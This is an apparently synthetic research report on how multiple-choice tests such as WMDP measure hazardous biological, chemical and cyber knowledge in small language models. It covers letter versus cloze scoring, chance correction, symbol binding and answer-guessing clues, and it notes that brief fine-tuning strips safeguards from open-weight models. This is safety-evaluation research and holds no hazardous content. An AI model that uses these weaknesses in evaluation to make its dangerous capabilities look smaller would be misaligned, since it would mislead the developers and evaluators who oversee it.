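# Recognition and Free Recall in Measuring the Hazardous Knowledge of Small Language Models

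## Recognition, recall and the tests used for hazardous knowledge

In AI safety, hazardous knowledge means technical information that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Before releasing a language model, developers usually try to estimate how much of this information it has absorbed from its training text. They typically use a multiple-choice test and count how often the model picks the right answer from four options. Someone trying to misuse the model would have no such options to show it and would depend on whatever it wrote in response to a question. Developers therefore have to infer what the model can produce from how well it recognizes correct answers. For small models in particular, it is unclear whether this inference is sound, or whether it overestimates or underestimates what they can produce.

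Developers do draw conclusions about a model's hazardous knowledge from closed-ended tests. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of open Google models that includes a 4-billion-parameter version. Google gave these models multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a closed-ended test on chemical hazards, and concluded that their knowledge in these domains "is low".

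A mistake in this estimate matters more when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. A company that hosts a model can add a filter or withdraw the model if it discovers a problem, but nobody can do that with copies people have downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that no wholesale rollback of downloaded weights is possible. It adds that users can modify open models at will, and that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards against such tampering. So a developer can't rely much on the model's refusals and has to consider what the model knows. Underestimating that knowledge is also worse than overestimating it, because the developer can later release a useful model it delayed or withheld, but can't recall a hazardous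 one it has released.

### Recognition and free recall

Recognition means picking or confirming a correct answer that the test supplies. Free recall means producing the correct answer from the question alone. Psychologists have long studied the same distinction in human memory, such as the difference between finding a name in a list and remembering it without the list. Dual-process theories hold that people use related but partly distinct mechanisms for the two tasks.

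Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, extend the distinction to language models. In their example, "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests recognition and "What is the capital of France?" tests recall. They suggest that recall should be harder because confirming an answer means choosing among very few outputs, while writing one means getting a whole sequence of words right, with a chance of error at each step. They also point out that recognition depends on the wrong answers offered, since "London" is harder to reject than "Banana". A recognition score therefore reflects the choice of wrong answers as well as the model.

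The recognition-recall gap, which Davidson and colleagues call the "generation-verification gap", is the difference between a model's recognition and free-recall accuracy on the same facts. In practice, the terms "recognition" and "recall" are used loosely. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon describes a four-option test as its measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall". By the definitions used here, that test measures recognition, and a reader who took the label literally would think that Amazon had already tested free recall.

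### One question, scored three ways

Much depends on how a question is scored, as a harmless example shows. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne and D. Perth. The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

Letter scoring shows the model the question $q$ and the four labelled options $a_1,\dots,a_4$. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The tester looks only at the probabilities of the four labels and takes the highest as the model's answer:

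$$\hat{y}_{\text{letter}}=\arg\max_{L\in\{A,B,C,D\}} \; p(L \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_4)$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.31, B 0.38, C 0.16 and D 0.05. The tester records B and marks it correct. Because the letter stands in for the answer, the model has to connect "Canberra" to "B", a skill known as symbol binding. Some testers instead have the model write out its choice. In Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a public implementation of the hazardous-knowledge test described later, the model must reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. This variant also requires the model to follow a format, so a small model could presumably lose points for reasons unrelated to biology.

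Cloze scoring hides the options. The model sees only the question, and the tester computes how probable each answer text would be as a continuation, adjusts for length, and takes the highest:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{cloze}}=\arg\max_{i} \; \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log p\left(a_i^{\,j} \mid q, a_i^{\,1},\dots,a_i^{\,j-1}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th token of answer $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) makes the same adjustment by taking the $n$-th root of the product of the token probabilities. Without this adjustment, the score would favour short answers, because every extra token lowers the total.

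Suppose "Sydney" is a single token with probability 0.35, while "Canberra" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.28 and 0.95. The full text "Canberra" has probability 0.27, less than Sydney's. After the length adjustment, Canberra scores higher, with an average natural log probability of −0.66 per token against −1.05 for Sydney. If the other two cities score lower still, the tester again records a correct answer.

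For a free answer, the model is also given only the question, but it has to write the answer itself. If it takes the most probable token at each step, it starts with "Sydney", because 0.35 is higher than 0.28, and so gets the answer wrong.

| Method | What the model is shown | What counts as its answer | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | Question and four labelled options | The most probable label | Canberra, correct |
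| Cloze scoring | Question only | The supplied text with the highest length-adjusted probability | Canberra, correct |
| Free answer | Question only | Whatever it writes | Sydney, wrong |

The model, the prompt and the probabilities are the same in the last two rows. Cloze scoring gave credit because the tester supplied the word "Canberra" and checked only whether it had a higher probability than three wrong options. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would earn the same point if the three wrong options had lower probabilities. **Cloze scoring therefore lies between recognition and free recall, because the tester still supplies the options even though the model doesn't see them.** A cloze score does not measure the share of questions that a model could answer unprompted.

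Repeated questioning doesn't fully close the gap between recognition and recall either. If the user samples answers instead of taking the most probable one, this model writes "Canberra" about 27% of the time and "Sydney" 35% of the time. Someone who didn't already know the capital would have no reason to prefer "Canberra", the less frequent answer.

Cloze scoring can also err in the other direction. The 2022 paper notes that the method combines how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language, so a correct answer in unusual wording can score lower than a familiar phrase. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, adds that the choice of length adjustment is ambiguous and that the method can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

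*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes two designs that fall between recognition and free recall. The first is a hybrid format that lists the options without letters and then scores the answer texts. This removes symbol binding, but the model still sees the candidate answers. The second ignores the wrong options and records the probability of the correct text. Without length adjustment, this is the chance that the model, sampled at random, would begin its reply with exactly those words. It is probably the closest measure to free recall that a tester can compute without grading written answers, although it gives no credit for a correct answer phrased differently.

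### The WMDP benchmark

Most public figures on hazardous knowledge come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first release had 4,157 questions, so its scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

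Academics and technical consultants started with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through, and wrote questions an attacker might face at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The makers removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two further specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers then assessed the set against US export controls.

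The benchmark has "proxy" in its name because its questions stand in for truly dangerous ones, which would help attackers if published with their answers. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, a neighbour of it or one component of it. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language account from the organisation that led the project, confirms that the makers deliberately left the most hazardous questions out of the public set. A WMDP score is therefore an indirect measure of what a developer wants to know, for two reasons. The facts tested are only adjacent to hazardous knowledge, and the model only has to pick the right answers. Li and colleagues ran a check on the first of these limits, which this report covers with the evidence on usable technical detail.

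Li and colleagues chose four-option questions because multiple choice was already a common way to test knowledge in language models and gave researchers an automatic, repeatable measure. Testers also do not need to have a model write hazardous text and then pay an expert to judge it. Li and colleagues use letter scoring, giving the model no solved examples and taking the most probable of A, B, C and D as its answer. Blind guessing gives 25%. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, scored 63.7% in biology, 44.0% in cybersecurity and 45.8% in chemistry, while GPT-4 scored 82.2%, 55.3% and 64.7%.

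The three subsets test memory to different degrees. By the published category counts, roughly 880 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret assembly code, program functions or network packets. Answering these is closer to reading than to recall, so the distinction between recognition and free recall fits them less well than it fits the biology and chemistry questions.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google similarly calls the information in its own multiple-choice questions necessary but not sufficient for severe harm. Google also asks its models open-ended questions and has domain experts judge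 the answers, though not for chemistry.

On this reading, the reason for caution about high scores is that a model may be unable to assemble facts into a plan. This takes for granted that it can state the facts. Li and colleagues expect adversaries to use models as "knowledge engines", which describes free recall, yet on hazardous material they examine free text only in an experiment on attacks, with one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity. Low scores are reassuring only if a model that knows a fact will also pick it from a list. That assumption seems safe enough for a large model but may not hold for a very small one.

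WMDP is still used before open-weight releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a far larger model, with 501 billion parameters. It includes WMDP's chemistry questions and treats them as a forced-choice test of knowledge that does not establish that a model can cause harm.

### The rival claims

One claim is that multiple choice overstates what a small model could tell someone. A model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing and some more by using clues in the options (a share of WMDP's questions can be guessed this way). Seeing the correct answer may also trigger a weak association that the model would never have recalled unprompted. Davidson and colleagues provide support for this last point. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. If the claim is right,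 accuracy on WMDP should fall sharply without the options.

The opposite claim is that multiple choice understates what a small model knows, because the model may know a fact but handle the format badly. Qian and colleagues compared scoring methods on 26 models of 2 billion parameters and found lettered multiple choice the least informative and cloze scoring the most. The lettered format's disadvantage was smaller in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The 2-billion-parameter models had only early-stage training, the format comparison used Norwegian and Finnish tasks, and the study judged formats by how well scores tracked training progress. None of the questions concerned hazardous knowledge. If the claim is right, small models that score near chance on lettered multiple choice should do noticeably better under cloze scoring.

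A third claim is that the recognition-recall gap grows as models shrink. The proposed explanation is that a small model has less room for rarely mentioned facts and stores them only well enough to recognize them. If so, the same WMDP score would indicate less recallable knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model than in an 8-billion-parameter one. The claim is hard to test because trouble with the multiple-choice format would lower the smallest models' recognition scores and could hide a gap. The result can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A model that scores 60% on recognition and 40% on recall has the same 20-point gap as one that scores 30% and 10%, but the ratio is 1.5 for the first and 3 for the second.

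These claims are compatible. Multiple-choice tests could understate a model's hazardous knowledge at 1 billion parameters and overstate it at 8 billion, and a developer would then need a different correction for each size.

"Small" here means roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind released two current examples, E2B and E4B, in 2026 as part of its Gemma 4 family. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 billion counting large lookup tables that need little compute. E4B has 4.5 billion, or 8 billion with the tables. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, both can run offline on a phone.

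Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from the upper part of this range, from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters such as Zephyr-7B and the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Conclusions about a 1-billion-parameter model are often extrapolated. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model of 2023 may also be a poor guide to a phone-sized model today. E4B, for example, scores 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test that is also multiple choice, while the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model scores 67.6% with its reasoning mode off.

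## Scores near chance: missing knowledge or trouble with the format

A small model that scores about 25% on WMDP may have learned almost none of the answers, or it may have learned many of them but fail to pick the matching letter. The score is the same either way, so it helps to work out first how much knowledge a model could have and still score at chance if the format caused no trouble.

### Correcting for guesses

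The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, it gets all of those right and a quarter of the rest:

$$\text{accuracy}=k+\frac{1-k}{4}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-0.25}{0.75}$$

This $k$ is the chance-corrected score. Zephyr-7B's 63.7% in biology gives a $k$ of 52%, and its 45.8% in chemistry gives 28%. The correction is largest for low scores, where 30% corresponds to knowing fewer than 7% of the answers.

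Blind guessers don't all score exactly 25%, though. A single guess is right with probability 0.25, which gives it a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Over $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from 25%) is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.1875}{n}}$$

About 95% of blind guessers would score within 1.96 standard errors of 25%. Dividing that margin by 0.75 converts it into a share of known answers, and multiplying by the number of questions, $n$, gives the number of answers a model could know without scoring above the range expected from guessing.

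| WMDP subset | Questions | Standard error at chance | Range for 95% of blind guessers | Known answers the range could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.2 points | 22.6% to 27.4% | about 40 |
| Chemistry | 408 | 2.1 points | 20.8% to 29.2% | about 23 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 points | 23.1% to 26.9% | about 50 |

On the biology questions, a model that knows 40 answers and guesses at the other 1,233 gets about 348 right, or 27.4%. A blind guesser averages 318 and reaches 348 roughly one time in forty, so a tester who sees a score of 27% can't be very confident which kind of model produced it. A model would have to know nearly 60 answers for the test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a guesser.

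Forty answers out of 1,273 is 3%, which a developer could ignore for most purposes, but it matters more if all forty concern one topic. Breaking the score down by topic doesn't help much, because the margin of error widens as the number of questions falls. On a topic with 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a model could know 11 of the answers without scoring clearly above chance.

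A bigger problem is that the formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. Take the question "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" with the options Ouagadougou, Bamako, Paris and Lima. A model that connects Paris with France and Lima with Peru can rule out those two options and guess correctly half the time, even if it doesn't associate Ouagadougou with Burkina Faso. If it can do this on every question, it scores 50%, which the formula converts to a $k$ of 33%, but the model might be unable to state a single answer unprompted.

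O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models only until they reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A model with that score might know a third of the answers and guess the rest, rule out two options on every question and guess between the others, or, more plausibly, do some of each. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Clues in the wording of the options, which the next section covers, can also help a model score well without knowing the answer.

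Tempting wrong answers have the opposite effect. Suppose a model knows one answer in ten, and tempting wrong options reduce its success rate on the other questions to one in six. Its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6, or 25%, and the formula gives a $k$ of zero. So even when a model has no trouble with the format, the corrected score is an estimate that depends on the know-or-guess assumption, and it can be higher or lower than the share of answers the model knows.

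### Choosing the content and naming the letter

Trouble with symbol binding can hide far more knowledge than the margin for guessing does. Suppose a model picks out the right content for a share $k$ of the questions, matches that content to its letter for a share $b$ of those, and otherwise names a letter at random. Its chance-corrected score is then $k \times b$. A model with $k$ = 30% and $b$ = 10% scores 27.25%, which is inside the range for blind guessing in biology, even though it identified the right answer to about 380 questions. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same product.

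A model that can't bind letters to the answers they label often favours one letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, the 2022 paper that gave symbol binding its name, describes a question that offered GPT-3 pizza, a lollipop and French beans, in that order. GPT-3 gave A the highest probability, and it still chose A when pizza and French beans swapped places. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always answers A scores 25%, the same as random guessing.

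*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* measures binding by asking each question with its options in every possible order and counting how often the model chooses its most frequent answer. A model that binds perfectly scores 100%, even if it is always wrong. One that always says A scores 25%, because each of the four answers is in position A in six of the 24 orders. On 100 elementary science questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 stayed close to 25%. Size alone did not ensure a high score, since Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with 178 billion parameters, did worse than the smaller GPT-3.

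One comparison in the same paper comes close to isolating the effect of the format. OpenAI made its Instruct model by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. On OpenBookQA, the science test just mentioned, the two models' best cloze scores were almost equal, at 57.4% for GPT-3 and 58.4% for Instruct, but their letter scores were 41.4% and 77.4%. Most of this 36-point gain probably came from handling the format better, because training that taught the model so much elementary science would very likely have raised its cloze score by more than one point.

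In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test that rules out missing knowledge as a cause of wrong answers. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. Without the options, every model in the study wrote the right colour every time, so a model that fails the lettered version must be having trouble with the format.

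The researchers gave this test to copies of Olmo 0724 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in training. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of a run of about 652,000 steps. Some copies that had just learned the format still did badly on harder tests, so the skill doesn't simply come with knowledge.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the skill is fragile at first. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps the model ranked the right letter highest by only a small margin, which kept growing with further training. When the margin is small, a preference for one letter can change the answer. In the Canberra example from the previous section, the model gave B, the right letter, a probability of 0.38 and A a probability of 0.31. A preference that multiplied A's probability by 1.3 would raise it to 0.40, and the model would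 answer A instead of B.

A model that seems to prefer the letter A may instead prefer whichever answer comes first, since A is always first when the labels run from A to D. A tester can separate the two preferences by shuffling the labels while leaving the answer texts in place. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) did this in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both in the size range this report covers. The internal activity at the labels mostly followed the order of the list in the Llama model, but also depended on the letters in the Qwen model.

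Their main result concerns timing. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a model's internal activity, on school science questions. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers could already identify the option the model had selected. When the researchers shuffled the labels, probes at that point still identified the position of the selected text but not its letter, while probes just before the answer identified the letter but not the position. The researchers then took the activity used by the probes and copied it from one run of the model into another. This had almost no effect on the model's answer letter when done right after the options, but a strong effect when done at the last token before the answer.

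These models, then, briefly represent a winning answer before converting it to a letter. A weaker model could plausibly lose the answer at this stage. It is still unknown whether weaker models do, because both models in the study handle this kind of question well, and Wong and colleagues did not measure how much position preference affects the answers. Looking for the winning answer inside a model that scores at chance would test this directly.

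### Letter and cloze scores side by side

An easier way to look for hidden knowledge is to score the same questions both by letter and by cloze. *OLMES* does this for 15 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt includes five solved examples. The figures below are for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a broad test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

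| Base model | ARC-Easy, letter | ARC-Easy, cloze | MMLU, letter | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0% | 78.9% | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6% | 75.3% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6% | 81.5% | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4% | 86.6% | 66.6% | 51.1% |

Falcon-7B is the clearest case of a model that scores near chance despite knowing the material. It does no better than guessing on school science questions when it has to answer with a letter, but it gets four in five right in the cloze format. Testing it for hazardous knowledge by letter would therefore have revealed very little about what it knows.

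The two OLMo rows compare OLMo-7B with OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of the same size. Taken at face value and corrected for guessing, the letter scores on MMLU would mean that the earlier version knows 4% of the answers and the later one 39%. The cloze scores differ by only 2 points. Some of the improvement in knowledge is probably real, because cloze scores tend to level off late in training and miss part of what a stronger model knows. But a ninefold increase is not believable, and much of it must come from the later version's new ability to use the letter format.

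Letter scoring doesn't start to work at any particular model size. StableLM2-1.6B can answer by letter, but the larger Falcon-7B can't. In a longer list of 40 models, *OLMES* reports that Qwen2-0.5B scores 45.3% on MMLU by letter. The amount and kind of training seem to matter more than size. OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, even though its cloze score was already above chance. The letter score then rose above the cloze score.

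The standard therefore calls for scoring every model both ways and keeping the better result. This is sensible for comparing models in general, and erring on the high side is a further advantage when measuring hazardous knowledge. The method raises scores only slightly. For a model that knows nothing, the better of two independent scores on WMDP's biology questions would average 25.7% instead of 25%.

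### Small models released more recently

The models that do worst in that comparison are old, and few people would choose one now. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared letter and cloze scoring on 22 newer models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. With no solved examples in the prompt, the models averaged 63.6% on MMLU under letter scoring and 40.1% under cloze scoring. Letter scores were higher even for the smallest instruction-tuned models. The table also includes HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

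| Instruction-tuned model | MMLU, letter | MMLU, letter, ten examples | MMLU, cloze | HellaSwag, letter | HellaSwag, letter, one example | HellaSwag, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.0% | 49.5% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.8% | 47.4% | 35.1% | 25.2% | 31.4% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.1% | 62.1% | 35.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6% | 61.8% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 58.5% | 70.0% |
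| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 77.3% | 41.4% | 25.9% | 82.2% | 71.6% |

The format of exam questions no longer keeps these small models at chance, but it still causes them some trouble. Ten solved examples raise the letter score on MMLU by about 3 points for Qwen3-8B and by more than 6 for Qwen3-0.6B. Since the examples come from other questions, they are unlikely to supply the missing facts. Li and colleagues' method for WMDP uses no solved examples, so it may understate what a very small model can recognize by a similar amount. That error would be much smaller than the 55-point gap between Falcon-7B's two scores on school science.

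A model that handles one lettered test may still do badly on another, as results on HellaSwag show. With no examples, Qwen3-8B scores 25.9%, which suggests it knows none of the answers, but one example raises its score to 82.2%. An example helps Llama-3.2-1B much less, and even with ten it reaches only 35.2% by letter, far below its cloze score. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have this trouble because they learn by predicting how text continues, so a continuation task suits cloze scoring and clashes with a request for a letter. MMLU is a better guide to WMDP than HellaSwag is, because WMDP consists of exam-style questions, but a tester who rewrote those questions as sentences to complete could run into the same problem.

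Solved examples can also lower a model's score. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B, before instruction tuning, scores 42.3% on MMLU by letter with no examples and 33.4% with five. Its cloze score with five examples is higher, at 36.9%, so a tester who always gave five examples, as *OLMES* does, would conclude that the model can't yet use the letter format properly. A tester who gave none would conclude the opposite. The instruction-tuned version's letter score rises slightly with examples.

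The newest small models in the study are from the 2025 Qwen3 family. The study does not cover the phone-sized Gemma 4 models described in the previous section. The format problem has shrunk quickly, so it would be surprising if it were worse in those models, but a tester can check this in a few minutes.

### Does practice with the format reveal hidden biology?

The comparisons so far use general tests. O'Brien and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether multiple choice understates a model's hazardous knowledge. They removed material related to biological threats from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which then did worse on WMDP's biology questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. The obvious explanation is that the filtered models never learned the facts. But filtering could in principle also have removed text that teaches a model how to take a test,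 in which case the low scores would partly reflect trouble with the format.

If the models know the biology but have trouble with the format, practice with the format should raise their scores. The researchers fine-tuned models of this size on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, and the biology score rose by only about 2 points. After correction for guessing, the gain amounts to fewer than 3% of the answers, or about 34 questions if applied to the full set of 1,273. It is also hard to distinguish from noise, since the difference between two independent scores near chance has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the models had known much more biology than their original scores showed, the gain should have been much larger.

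Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and could give a model each question with or without its abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstracts. They could evidently read a biology question, find the answer and name its letter, so trouble with lettered biology questions can't explain their low scores on WMDP. The experiment works like the colour test but uses material much closer to the subject.

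These results count against the "understates" claim for models of about 7 billion parameters with reasonably modern training, but they don't carry over to every small model. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion included extra instructional text. Their models could probably already use the format, so extra practice had little room to help. The researchers copied their architecture from Pythia, an older family of open models, and the Pythia model of nearly 7 billion parameters scores 24.9% on ARC-Easy by letter and 72.6% by cloze. Models with the same architecture can evidently differ in whether they can use the format, depending on their training.

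A large rise in the letter score after format practice would have been harder to interpret than the small one. It wouldn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along, because practice can also teach a model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that they saw such tricks when they attacked the filtered models by altering their internal activity, since multiple-choice scores on the biology questions rose but cloze scores did not. The small rise is informative mainly because it limits how much either existing knowledge or new tricks could have added to the score.

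### What to check before calling a chance score ignorance

The most useful check is to test the model in the same format on material it certainly knows. The colour task is enough for this, as long as the tester keeps the prompt, the labels and the number of solved examples the same as for WMDP. Easy science questions are a good addition because they are closer to the real test. Falcon-7B would have failed them, so a developer could not have used its score on hazardous questions to judge what it knew.

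The evaluator should also count how often the model chose each letter. On 1,273 questions, random guessing should produce each letter about 25% of the time, give or take 2.4 points. A model that answers A to 60% of the questions has a preference that may be masking knowledge. The evaluator should also compare the counts with the answer key. If B is correct in 28% of cases, a model that always answers B will score 28% and appear to have some knowledge. Asking each question four times, with the correct answer once at each letter, removes this effect. Asking it in all 24 orders is a stricter version.

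The evaluator should then run the questions with and without solved examples, in both cloze and letter formats. Choosing one format in advance by reading the questions is a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgements about which format suited each question. Its choices lowered MMLU scores in all 22 models, by an average of 7.9 points, compared with using each model's better format throughout.

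If a model passes the format checks and still scores around 25% on every version of WMDP's biology questions, the evaluator has good grounds to say that it recognizes few of the answers. The report should still give the margin of error, because a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random could score this low while knowing about 40 of the answers.

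## How often the answer can be guessed from the options

Although a score near chance can hide knowledge, a score well above chance can also mislead, because a model may find the right answer from clues in the options without knowing the fact. Researchers look for such clues with a choices-only test, in which they delete the question, show the model the four options, and count how often it picks the right one. If the options contained no clues, it would score about 25%.

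O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on three fairly large open models, using WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorized questions are unlikely to be the main reason for these scores, because the training data of Llama 3.3, which did best, reportedly ends in December 2023, about three months before WMDP came out.

All three models picked the right answer to the same 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. Given their actual scores, they would all have been right on only about 179 if their successes were unrelated, so they must be responding to much the same things in the options. The researchers set the 405 questions aside and called the other 868 the "robust" subset.

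The robust subset still contains clues, because a question was removed only if all three models guessed the answer correctly. The published totals imply that the models averaged about 30% on the remaining 868 questions when they saw only the answer options. If no clues were left, the average would be just under 24%, because removing those questions also removes some lucky guesses.

### The longest answer

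The simplest clue is length. A question writer often has to add detail to make the correct answer fully true, while a wrong answer can be short. Suppose a question asks what a lighthouse is for, and the options are "To store grain", "To collect tolls", "To house soldiers" and "To warn ships of nearby rocks and help them find their position at night". Someone who always picks the longest option would answer correctly without seeing the question.

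On WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) report in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that the longest answer is correct in 42% of questions. Both groups used the same 1,273 questions, so the difference of about 50 questions can't be due to sampling error or a change of version.

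The two figures most likely differ because the papers measured length differently. Neither paper states whether length means characters, words or tokens, or how ties were handled. Ties are more common when counting words than characters, and a rule that credits ties gives a higher figure than one that requires the correct answer to be strictly the longest. Anyone with the question set could check this in a few minutes. Both figures are far above 25%, even though picking the longest option requires no knowledge of biology.

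Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also a clue, because Farrell and colleagues found that they are correct most of the time when they appear. The small model they tested was likely to choose these options whatever the others were. It even chose "All of the above" when shuffling had put it first, with no options above it. O'Brien's team asked Claude to write new biology questions with options of similar length and a correct answer that was not the longest.

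### Scores without the guessable questions

The 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered text scores 52.79% on the full biology set. It gets 73.33% of the guessable questions right and 43.20% of the rest. The researchers also tested six popular open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table are corrected for blind guessing, as described in the previous section.

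| Model | All 1,273 | 405 guessable | 868 robust | Corrected, all | Corrected, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 37% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 48% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 85.68% | 53.69% | 52% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 87.65% | 56.45% | 55% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 56% | 44% |
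| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 59% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 63% | 53% |

Dropping the guessable questions lowers every model's score by 8 to 10 points but doesn't change their order, so a developer who only wants to know which of two models knows more biology can use the full set. However, the full set overstates how much each model knows, and correcting for this matters more for weak models, which small models usually are. The 6.9-billion-parameter model loses about a third of its apparent knowledge, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct loses about a sixth.

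Some of this drop is probably unrelated to guessing. Well-known facts may be easier both to guess and to know, which would make the robust subset harder. The 43.20% figure is a better estimate than 52.79% of what the model recognizes without help from clues, but it may be somewhat too low for the full set.

### The same question in 24 orders

Farrell and colleagues were testing a way to remove knowledge from a model, so they needed questions the model could answer without guessing. They used gemma-2b-it, an instruction-tuned Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions (44.0%) correctly. Correcting for guessing lowers this to about 320 questions (25%) answered from knowledge.

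The researchers then asked each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model got right every time. That left 172 questions, or 13.5%.

Shuffling the options removes the luck that comes from position. A model that names letters at random has practically no chance of being right in all 24 orders. But a model that picks the same answer text every time will be right in all 24 orders or wrong in all of them. If its reason for picking that text has nothing to do with the question, it will still pass about a quarter of the time.

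The researchers therefore repeated the test without the questions. Gemma-2b-it still chose the right answer in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions, and in at least 20 orders for 72, including those 39. Removing the 39 leaves 133 questions, or 10% of the full set, and removing all 72 leaves 100, or 8%. Depending on the method, this small model's measured knowledge ranges from 8% to 25% of the answers.

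The lower figures come from a strict criterion that can also reject real knowledge, since a single slip in 24 attempts disqualifies a question. Suppose that a model knows a fact and names the right letter 97% of the time, with each slip independent of the others. Its chance of passing is

$$0.97^{24}\approx 0.48$$

so the test would throw out about half of what this model knows. A fixed preference does even more damage. The correct answer sits at D in six of the 24 orders, so a model that never answers D fails every question, even if it knows all the answers and scores 75% across the orders. Small models are prone to preferences of this kind, as the previous section described.

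Taking out the 39 questions can also discard real knowledge. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) argues that a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore it when it is there. Gemma-2b-it may know some of those 39 facts and also be able to guess them. A strict filter made sense for Farrell's team, who wanted to avoid counting lucky guesses as knowledge. Underestimating is the worse mistake for a developer, who therefore shouldn't treat 10% as an upper limit.

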